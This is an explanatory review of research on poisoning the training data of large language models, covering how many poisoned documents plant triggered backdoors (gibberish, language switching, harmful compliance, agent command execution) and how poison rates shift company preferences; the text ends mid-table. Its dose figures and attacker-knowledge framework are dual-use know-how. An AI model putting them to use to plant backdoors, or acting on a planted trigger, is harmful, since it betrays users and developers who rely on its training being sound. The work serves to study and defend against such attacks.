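# Data poisoning of large language models: how much poison it takes, and what the attacker needs to know

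## What is data poisoning, and how is its strength measured?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models are exposed to this attack because their developers collect most of the training text from the public web, where almost anyone can write. Researchers often study how much poison an attacker needs and how much the attacker must know about the model. Their results are hard to compare because research groups define "success" and "dose" differently, and the same experiment can look alarming or negligible depending on the unit used to measure the dose.

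### How developers train a language model, and where outsiders can supply text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an optimiser (the rule that turns errors into corrections) adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output. The pretrained model can continue a passage of text but does not reliably answer questions.

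Post-training turns the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer continues training the model on example conversations with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to give answers like the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well, for instance when its code passes an automatic check.

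The training stages use very different amounts of data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a complete training pipeline for an agent, a model whose output runs as commands on a computer. They pretrained on about 100 billion tokens, then used roughly 144,000 examples for SFT, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks.

Pretraining is the stage an outsider can most easily reach. One route is through comments on web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 crawled pages and detected comments on 3.4% of them. Post-training data usually comes from private collections, so an attacker needs some kind of inside access. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note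 that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors and that an attacker could become one, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less. Preference data is similarly vulnerable through the people who supply the judgements. To poison reinforcement learning, an attacker would have to tamper with the tasks or with the checks that score them.

### What the attacker wants

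Most of the experiments concern backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or a pattern. Souly and colleagues planted one backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish and another that makes it switch from English to German. Hu and colleagues planted one that makes an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. Backdoors appeal to attackers because a developer who tests the model on ordinary prompts sees ordinary behaviour and has no reason to try the trigger.

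Poisoning that shifts a model's beliefs or preferences needs no trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one car maker over another, and checked whether the models showed the same preference on questions that were not in the training data. Here the attacker wants to influence the model's users, and anyone who asks about the subject may get a biased answer. Ordinary questions can therefore reveal the bias, but a small bias may be hard to tell from an opinion the model would have picked up anyway.

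The third aim is a general loss of quality. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes an old example from spam filtering. A spammer fills junk mail with ordinary dictionary words, and the filter comes to treat those words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. The damage is indiscriminate, so the filter's owner will probably notice it.

The gibberish backdoor fits the definition of a backdoor above because the model writes normally until the trigger appears. However, researchers also call it a denial-of-service attack, and Graf and colleagues group nonsense responses to chosen phrases with attempts to degrade the model.

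Two further terms describe how widely an attack works. A trigger is universal if it works regardless of the rest of the prompt. Poison transfers if an attacker designs it on one model and it also works on another. The two properties are independent. A universal trigger might work in one model but do nothing in a second, and poison that transfers to ten models might plant a trigger that works only in requests about file management, for example.

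### Measures of success

The standard measure for a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. A high ASR alone doesn't show that the trigger causes the behaviour, because a model that always answered in German would score 100% on the language-switching test. Souly and colleagues therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of outputs without the trigger in which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share when the prompt contains a similar but wrong trigger. Near-trigger accuracy shows whether the model has learned the exact trigger or something vaguer, such as "any odd phrase". An attacker wants all three measures to be 100%.

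Clean accuracy in this sense covers only the planted behaviour. A model could keep to English but reason less well than before, so Souly and colleagues also ran one of their poisoned models through standard benchmarks, and no score moved by more than one percentage point. For attacks on classifiers, Suciu and colleagues use a performance drop ratio, which is the poisoned model's performance divided by the clean model's. A ratio of 1 means no visible damage.

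Gibberish calls for another measure, because there is no single wrong answer to count. Perplexity expresses how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) ),

and a value of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent text has low perplexity and random tokens have very high perplexity. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and took the difference in average perplexity between the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase above 50 as a success, on the ground that the text had then visibly degraded. That threshold is a judgement, though their successful attacks cleared it easily, with increases above 200. The larger limitation is that an average increase cannot be turned into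 a share of prompts. An attack that ruins half the outputs completely and one that ruins all of them partly could give the same number.

To measure preference shifts, Graf and colleagues took pairs of sentences that were identical except for swapped company names, and recorded how often the model gave the higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's choice. A model with no leaning would score 50%, but their clean models scored between 51% and 57%, so the effect of poisoning is measured as the change from the clean model of the same size. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens raised the score before fine-tuning from 52.5% to 71.5%. This 19-point rise is a change in relative probabilities, not the share of users who would read a slanted recommendation.

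### One attempt or thirty-two

Language models usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can give a harmless answer one time and the planted behaviour the next. Pass@1 is the share of sampled answers that show the planted behaviour. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers shows it.

Pass@32 can be far higher than the single-answer rate for the same model. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of showing the behaviour, the chance that none of the 32 shows it is 0.95³², or about 19%, so Pass@32 is about 81%. Reading 81% as the chance that a single triggered request goes wrong would overstate that chance by a factor of about sixteen.

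Hu and colleagues report both measures for their 4-billion-parameter agent, after a poison rate of 0.1% of pretraining tokens (about 500,000 documents, by extension from the count they give for a lower rate):

| Trigger | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@32 if all answers were equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text already in the user's request | 50.9% | 92.7% | nearly 100% |
| Rare string inserted into the input | 1.8% | 10.5% | about 44% |

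The last column is calculated from the first, and in the bottom row this expected figure is higher than the observed one. The first two columns are averages over three training runs of uneven strength, but allowing for that lowers the expected figure only to roughly 37%. The hits must therefore cluster, with a minority of prompts setting off the behaviour repeatedly and most never doing so. This makes the rare string far from universal by the definition above.

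Hu and colleagues justify Pass@32 by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for judging the danger of a remote attack, but Pass@1 is safer for comparison with other experiments, since most ASRs in the literature are based on one answer per prompt. Repeated sampling also inflates the false alarm rate. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples, which could look like nearly 2% under Pass@32, so a control has to use the same number of attempts as the test.

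### Counts and rates

There are two ways to state a dose of poison. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents or examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training data, by tokens unless stated otherwise. Converting one into the other takes the average length of a poisoned document and the size of the whole training set:

poison rate = (number of poisoned documents × tokens per document) ÷ total training tokens.

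In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the smallest dose that worked was 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens. They trained models on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, which came to 12 billion tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 260 billion for the 13-billion-parameter model. The same 250 documents therefore made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the smaller training set and 0.00016% in the larger.

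Converting a percentage back into a number of documents shows why the choice of unit matters so much. Suppose an attack always needed 0.1% of the training tokens. With documents of the same length, the attacker would have to plant about 7,100 to poison the small model and about 155,000 to poison the large one. If a fixed count were enough, the attacker would need no more documents for the large model than for the small one, and would have more places to plant them because the large model trains on more web text.

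The poisoned share of documents can also differ from the poisoned share of tokens, because documents vary in length. In their lowest-dose run, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the 250 above. But their documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so they used about 500,000 poisoned tokens in total, only about 20% more than the 420,000 in the other experiment.

Web comments further widen the gap between the share of documents poisoned and the share of text poisoned, because a comment is only part of its page. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen page has a 0.13% chance of getting the text into a training set. Many pages don't take comments, and the chance rises to about 4% once a comment has been placed. They note that if an attacker tried every page, the poisoned 0.13% would exceed Wikipedia's share of documents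 (0.067% in the collection they studied). This comparison overstates the amount of poisoned text, because their simulated comments averaged only 37.5 words. If each page had 1,000 words, comments on 0.13% of pages would make up only about 0.005% of the text.

Repetition also complicates measuring the dose. In their training experiments, Graf and colleagues drew the poison for each model from 40 question-and-answer pairs. To fill 0.1% of the largest model's roughly 52 billion training tokens, each pair would have to recur about 25,000 times. Both "40 texts" and "a million insertions" correctly describe that dose, but repeating 40 texts teaches a model something very different from what a million separate documents would.

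### What the attacker may know

Security researchers traditionally sort attackers by their access to the model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions: a white-box attacker knows the model completely, a black-box attacker can only send it queries, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

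These categories don't fit pretraining poison well. The attacker has to publish the text before the model exists, so there are no final weights to inspect and nothing to query. Instead, the attacker has to make informed guesses about what the developer will do, perhaps with the help of a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and uses to design or test the poison.

The FAIL model, developed by Suciu and colleagues, describes an attacker in finer detail, along four dimensions. Features, Algorithms and Instances cover what the attacker knows, and Leverage covers what the attacker can control. The model was designed for classifiers, such as malware detectors, so the last column below adapts it to language models.

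| Dimension | What it covers in a classifier | Nearest equivalent in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which properties of the input the attacker can read | The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the chat format, which marks off the user's words from the assistant's |
| Algorithms | The type of model, its training method and its parameters | The architecture, the weights, the optimiser and the rest of the training recipe |
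| Instances | How much of the training set the attacker has | The mixture of clean data, and any overlap with data the attacker can obtain |
| Leverage | Which properties of the input the attacker can change | How much text the attacker can plant, at which training stage, and whether as whole documents or fragments |

Separating the dimensions is useful because ignorance of one can reduce an attack's success much more than ignorance of another. When Suciu and colleagues attacked an Android malware detector with full knowledge, they succeeded in 50% of cases. When their surrogate model included only 60% of the detector's features, success fell to 12%. The attack still appeared to work 77% of the time on the surrogate, so an attacker with a poor surrogate may not realize that it is poor.

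Suciu and colleagues also apply the scheme to other studies' threat models, asking for each dimension whether a study states the attacker's limits and whether it tests them. Hu and colleagues state these limits thoroughly. Their attacker does not know the architecture, tokenizer, clean data, optimisation details or chat format. However, all their models come from one architecture family and share a tokenizer and pretraining settings. Their results show that an uninformed attacker can succeed against that setup, but not how much better an informed one would have done.

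## How many poisoned documents does it take to plant a triggered behaviour?

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed the attacker controlled some percentage of it. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed control of 0.1% and planted several kinds of backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that Zhang's team trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Every model therefore saw the same number of poisoned tokens as well as the same percentage, so the results could not show whether the attack's success depended on the percentage or the number.

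The percentage assumption made large models look safer because they train on far more data, and most attackers couldn't write a fixed share of it. In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, or about six million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. A few attackers might still manage that, but someone with a few hundred web pages could not. Carlini and colleagues (2023) argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

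This reasoning relies on the assumption that extra clean text dilutes the poison. It may, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Theorists have started to work on when a fixed number of poisoned documents should be enough. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, the scaling exponents depend on the regime.

### The pretraining experiment

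In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount. Into each training set they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, which produced 72 models.

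Anthropic writes in its account of the study that the researchers planted the gibberish backdoor partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, become measurable only after fine-tuning for the relevant task.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. With 250, the increase in perplexity after the trigger was above 200 at the end of training, and an increase of 50 was the threshold for success. The table shows each number of poisoned documents as a share of the training tokens.

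| Model | Training tokens | 100 documents | 250 documents | 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0014%, failed | 0.0035%, worked | 0.0070%, worked |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.00042%, failed | 0.0011%, worked | 0.0021%, worked |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.00012%, failed | 0.00030%, worked | 0.00060%, worked |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00006%, failed | 0.00016%, worked | 0.00032%, worked |

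The share of poisoned text in the training data did not determine whether the attack worked. A share of 0.0014% failed to plant a backdoor in the 600M model, while about a ninth of that share succeeded in the 13B model. When the 600M model was trained on half the usual text, 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0028% of the tokens and still failed.

The training curves that Anthropic published support this finding. The 7B and 13B models start to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full training set contains 250 or 500. A model in the 500-document runs reaches that number after about half as much clean text, so Souly and colleagues could compare the same number of poisoned documents at two different shares of the training data within a single model size.

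The "near-constant" dose did vary somewhat between models. The 600M model needed more poison than the three larger models before it reacted, somewhere between 150 and 250 documents, and with 250 it began to respond only about three-quarters of the way through training. Its perplexity increase ended at about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 520 for the larger models. With 500 documents the differences mostly disappeared, and all four models ended with increases between about 355 and 460. So 250 documents was more than enough for the larger models but probably not far above the minimum for the smallest.

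A more serious problem is that the main comparison varies both model size and the amount of training text. The 13B model was trained on about 20 times as much text as the 600M model. If larger models are easier to poison and clean text dilutes poison, the two effects could cancel, and the required count would look constant even though the amount of clean text mattered. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that model size may be contributing in this way.

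The runs on half and double the optimal amount of text are better evidence than the headline comparison that the number of poisoned documents is what matters, because they hold model size fixed. The 600M model was trained on between 6 and 24 billion tokens and the 2B model on between 20 and 80 billion. For each model, the gibberish appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, whatever the amount of clean text. However, these runs cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smallest models.

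### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour to teach a model, because any collapse into random tokens counts as success. Souly and colleagues therefore also planted a second behaviour, a switch from English to German. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers would be closer to what people worry about, but nobody can see one until later training has taught the model to refuse, because a model fresh from pretraining will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger.

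To save money, the researchers continued an existing pretraining run instead of starting from scratch. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models released with training code and intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training about halfway through, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches, and ran it for 300 steps with poison mixed in. The poisoned share of training sequences varied between runs from 0.1% to 5%. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so the total number of poisoned sequences ranged from about 300 to about 15,000 per run.

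Runs with very different poison rates had roughly the same attack success rate (ASR) once the model had seen the same number of poisoned sequences. The exception was when poison was packed densely into single batches, where the attack needed more poisoned sequences to work. A low poison rate delayed the backdoor because the model took longer to see enough poisoned sequences, but the amount of clean text between them made little difference to how many were needed.

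They also tested whether training on clean text first protects a model from later poison. They took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into the original run and trained each one, at the same learning rate, on batches made up entirely of poison. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches. The last checkpoint was no harder to poison than the first, even though it had trained on about four times as much clean text.

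Four full batches contain about 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. Dense packing inflates that figure, so a German backdoor may need fewer, but the Pythia experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough. They cover only about 0.2% of the full pretraining run and use poison rates far above those in the from-scratch experiment. They do support the narrower claim that, for a second and more specific behaviour, the number of poisoned sequences predicts success better than their share of the training data.

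### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data over a wider range, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. They repeated each setting five times and reported the median.

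Again the count dominated. To summarise the results they fitted an equation to the measured ASRs, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

The term 0.86^β shrinks quickly as poison is added, and once it is close to zero the size of the dataset hardly matters. The equation gives these values:

| Poisoned examples | ASR with 1,000 examples in total | ASR with 100,000 examples in total |
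|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 85.7% | 85.5% |

On this fit, an attacker facing a hundred times more data needs only three or four extra poisoned examples to reach any given ASR. The fit also suggests that dilution matters when there are few poisoned examples. With 10, too few to work well, the larger dataset cuts the ASR by almost two-thirds, while with 50 the difference is only about 0.2 percentage points.

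The fit is best read as a guide to the shape of the curve. The fitted curve cannot exceed 86%, yet one Llama model examined closely, with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. (That model refused all harmful requests without the trigger, and 93% of those with a similar but wrong one.) Souly and colleagues warn that a slightly different choice of data or of permitted mathematical operations could have produced a different equation.

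The next experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that outsiders can fine-tune only through the company's online service. When the triggered behaviour was switching to German, ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those counts are 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Most of the data points for the largest dataset come from a single run each, because the runs were expensive. The fitted equation for this experiment crosses 80% earlier, at 32 to 37 examples, which is another reason not to rely on the fits for exact numbers.

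GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the model's size, the learning rate or the fine-tuning method. The learning rate alone can change the number needed severalfold. In these experiments, the number is therefore "near-constant" only as the clean data grows, with the model, the behaviour and the training setup held fixed.

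### Other counts from fine-tuning

The idea that about a hundred examples could be enough predates the dispute over whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked T5, an earlier type of language model that turns one text into another. Souly and colleagues report that the attack needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to give a chosen word or phrase a negative association. Wan and colleagues did not vary the mix of clean and poisoned data, so their result does not show whether 100 would be enough in a much larger dataset.

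*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, varied the number of poisoned examples in three attacks that unlock harmful answers. The simplest attack, which uses a single invented word as the trigger, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 82.71% with 100 poisoned examples and 87.88% with 400. Over the same range, the other two rose from 81% to 89% and from 86% to 95%. Most of the effect was already present at 100 examples, the lowest dose tested, so the threshold must lie below that.

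An unpoisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models in the benchmark, already gave harmful answers to 26% of the triggered prompts, so an ASR of 83% cannot all be attributed to the poison. The test set had only 120 prompts, so a difference of five points between two doses could be chance, although all three attacks did improve with dose. The model also saw each poisoned example five times, because training made five passes over the data. The benchmark's main setup for these attacks mixed 400 poisoned examples with 400 clean ones, so its results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data, which was 50%.

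Li and colleagues found that the same dose can work almost every time for one pairing of trigger and behaviour and hardly ever for another. For two of their behaviours, they drew on the same pool of 500 training instructions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the invented word reached an ASR of 94.5% when the planted behaviour was a fixed refusal, and 65% when it was hostile or negative text. A trigger made from an ordinary date phrase reached 55% and 5% on the same two tasks. They suspect the date phrase did worse because numbers are too indistinct for a large model to tie a behaviour to them.

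Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, give the clearest independent support for the claim that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset grows. Their poisoned examples contained no harmful answers, only harmful requests with a trigger, each answered with a single word of agreement. They tested 5 to 250 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, using Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

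As the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50, the share of triggered answers that began with the word of agreement rose to nearly 100%. With more than about 50, the models gave a harmful answer in 60% to 80% of triggered cases, while the 1B model did so in less than 15% of cases without the trigger. The threshold was about 50 examples whether these made up 5% or 0.5% of the data, and it did not differ noticeably between the two model sizes.

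GPT-3.5-turbo crossed the same threshold: after about 50 examples, it nearly always gave the one-word agreement. But it wrote nothing further, so the rate of harmful answers was close to zero. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, though they tested only one such model.

They also tried training data that contained only harmless requests. The agreement rate still reached 100%, but only after about 150 poisoned examples, and the 1B Llama model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of triggered harmful requests. The required count roughly tripled because the poisoned examples were less like the requests in the test, so any quoted number of documents needs a description of what those documents contain.

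### Clean data can also help the poison

The effect of poisoned data depends on more than the number of poisoned documents. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data makes the poison much stronger. In one of them, they instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 similar lists that the uninstructed model had written for other users, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned the name and to none of the others.

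Longer training does not explain this. Training on only the poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the attack success rate was 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and zero when none or all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help tie the odd behaviour to the trigger by showing the same task without it. If every training example contained both the trigger and the task, the behaviour could be tied to either. Unrelated clean data alone did not produce the effect.

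The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Another experiment used outdated bird names to make a model answer in a 19th-century manner. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded 77.3% of the time on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model. With 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same total size, it succeeded 7.7% of the time.

This may partly explain why clean data seemed to hinder the attacker so little in the other fine-tuning experiments. Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was refused, and Tan and colleagues did the same. The number of contrasting examples therefore rose with the number of poisoned ones. An attacker who can add only poisoned examples has to rely on the developer's data for the contrasting ones. That data will often include them, because developers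 train models to refuse harmful requests, but neither group tested what happens without them.

### How far the 250-document result reaches

Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so the smallest number that plants their gibberish backdoor is above 100 and at most 250. The training curves suggest that it is nearer the bottom of that range for the larger models, but a model that has been trained on 150 poisoned documents halfway through a long run is in a different state from one that has finished a run containing only 150. A defender therefore can't assume that fewer than 250 poisoned documents are safe.

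The amount of clean text varied about twentyfold between the smallest and largest Chinchilla-optimal runs. A run of 10 trillion tokens would be nearly 40 times longer than the longest in the study, so applying the result there means extrapolating further than the whole range of the main comparison. The number of poisoned documents needed might stay flat, or it might rise slowly, as the fine-tuning fits would suggest, which would make little difference to an attacker. Either way, the old assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data would be wrong by a wide margin, and this seems the safest conclusion about very large models. No model in the study had more than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold.

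The behaviours were also simple. Producing gibberish and changing language are easy to learn and score, and according to Anthropic, earlier work had already found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training. Hu and colleagues came closer to a realistic harm with an agent that runs commands, but the command they planted was a fixed string. They note that they have not shown that an attacker could plant commands that adapt to the system the agent runs on.

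For some aims, there may be no threshold number of poisoned documents. When Graf and colleagues poisoned a 65-million-parameter model to favour one company over another, its preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points at a poison rate of 0.001%, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. The shift grew gradually with the poison rate, so an attacker who wanted a bigger shift had to supply more text.

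Press coverage dropped most of these conditions. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* reported that the small dose can disrupt models regardless of their size. Nolan (2025), writing in *Fortune*, was more careful about the trigger, but still described the result as applying to large language models in general. Publicity by Souly and colleagues contributed to this. In a short notice on the website of an Oxford group that took part, two of them wrote that the attack works "regardless of model size or training data volume", although the models they went on to compare have only 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

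The poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared. For the reasons above, the experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in every model, and they give even less support to the idea that the backdoor would be permanent. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor during pretraining and at the end of it, before any of the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. They state that they have not demonstrated an attack that persists through realistic post-training. In small tests with the language-switching backdoor, a modest amount of corrective fine-tuning cut the ASR sharply. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns that controlled demonstrations in general do not show that any particular released model is malicious.

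The figure of 250 also refers to documents that end up in the training set, and an attacker would have to publish many more. Graf and colleagues estimate that 4% of comments already placed on web pages would survive. At that rate, an attacker would have to place more than 6,000 comments for 250 to survive, and each would be far shorter than the documents in the pretraining experiment. Anthropic similarly plays down the value of the result to attackers, arguing that they are mostly limited by the difficulty of getting any of their text into the training data. It says that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could just make that page longer.

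## When does the poisoned share of the data matter, rather than the count?

The experiments that found a near-constant count all planted a behaviour behind a trigger that almost never appears in clean text, so nearly every training example with the trigger taught that behaviour. An attacker who wants a model to favour one car maker, or to repeat a false claim about vaccines, lacks this advantage because the web already has plenty of text about cars and vaccines, and much of it contradicts what the attacker wants the model to learn.

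A simple calculation shows why the share could matter in such cases. Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data. If n_p poisoned passages and n_c clean passages answer the same question in opposite ways, the model gives the poisoned answer a probability of

n_p ÷ (n_p + n_c).

A rare trigger appears in no clean passages, so the probability of the poisoned response is 100%, however much other text the developer adds. If the poison instead targets a question that clean text also covers, 250 poisoned passages against 250 clean ones give a probability of 50%. If the developer then collects ten times as much web text and the poisoned passages stay at 250, the clean passages increase to 2,500 and the probability falls to about 9%. The probability depends on the poisoned share of the text on that one question, which can be thousands of times larger than the poison rate, the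 poisoned share of all the training data.

### How models handle contradictory text

Real models might not match frequencies and might, for instance, lean towards the truth because true statements fit together better. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, trained from scratch. Each of 5,000 mathematical problems appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then added up the probabilities the model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong one the error generator could have written, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only matches frequencies scores 50%.

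When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which gave them a small advantage, but even with equal lengths the correct ones received only 46.7% to 49.3%. When the errors were random, the largest model gave the correct solution 59.0%, but the smaller models did not favor it. This difference is bad for defenders, since a poisoner's claims will usually be consistent. However, with one false rule of a different design, the largest model gave the correct solution 55.6%, so a consistent falsehood is not always as probable as the truth.

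Larger models that already know the facts behave in a roughly similar way. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text containing only true and false versions of the same facts. When the false versions made up 10% of this text, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% and 100%, they gave it more than 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model.

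These figures understate how closely the models followed the mixture, because 25–35% of answers usually matched neither version. If 30% matched neither, the false version made up about 7–13% of the remaining answers at the 10% share and 39–47% at the 50% share. This is close to frequency matching, though what the models had learned before reduced the effect somewhat.

Two other findings from the same experiment fit the simple formula less well. The preference for a false answer tended to appear abruptly after a long period without change, whereas steady competition would suggest a gradual shift. Common, concrete facts also shifted more than specialised ones, although they should have been the hardest to change if clean text from the original pretraining protected them. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the share from that of the count, because every run lasted 12,000 steps,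 so a higher share also meant more false statements.

### Favouring one company over another

Graf and colleagues come closer to a realistic attack, because they mixed small amounts of poison into ordinary web text and trained on it from the start. They used three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured one company for reasons such as safety or cost. They put 40 of these into the training data and kept 20 for the test.

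They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The table shows how often each pretrained model assigned a higher probability to the sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped, averaged over the three rivalries. The numbers in brackets are the changes from the clean model, in percentage points.

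| Poisoned share of tokens | 65M | 150M | 260M | 709M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 53.2% | 53.3% | 52.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% (+3.0) | 57.9% (+4.7) | 59.8% (+6.5) | 63.2% (+11.1) | 63.7% (+11.2) |
| 0.01% | 64.8% (+9.5) | 69.2% (+16.0) | 68.4% (+15.1) | 69.8% (+17.6) | 71.2% (+18.7) |
| 0.1% | 73.9% (+18.6) | 73.3% (+20.1) | 73.0% (+19.6) | 72.9% (+20.7) | 71.5% (+19.0) |

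More poison gave a larger shift at every model size, but with steeply diminishing returns. In the 1.3B model, raising the poisoned share from 0.001% to 0.01% added 7.5 points, and the next tenfold increase added only 0.3. No model went above 74%, and it is unclear why the effect stops there. The wording of the poison mattered little at the highest dose. When Graf and colleagues repeated the highest-dose tests without the labels that mark text as a chat between a user and an assistant, the shifts stayed between 17.4 and 20.7 points across all formats and model sizes.

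The score records which sentence in each pair has the higher probability, but not by how much. This can make an effect look larger than it is, as Krestnikov's results show. In his largest model trained with random errors, the correct solution had a higher probability than the incorrect one in 87.4% of pairs, but received only 77.6% of their combined probability. A shift of 11 or 19 points in the score therefore does not mean that the model's probabilities moved by that much.

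### The same results by count

Graf and colleagues describe the effect on their pretrained models as roughly stable across sizes, particularly at the higher rates. This is true at 0.1%, but at 0.001% the shift rises from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

At a fixed poisoning rate, larger models train on more poisoned tokens because they train on more text overall. The 65M model trained on about 2.6 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens. The 1.3B model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the same rate meant about 520,000, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor.

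The results can therefore be rearranged to compare models that received similar numbers of poisoned tokens at rates that differ tenfold. The counts and pairings below are calculated from the published rates and model sizes. Graf and colleagues did not make this comparison.

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model, higher rate | Larger model, lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 to 284,000 | 65M at 0.01%: +9.5 | 709M at 0.001%: +11.1 |
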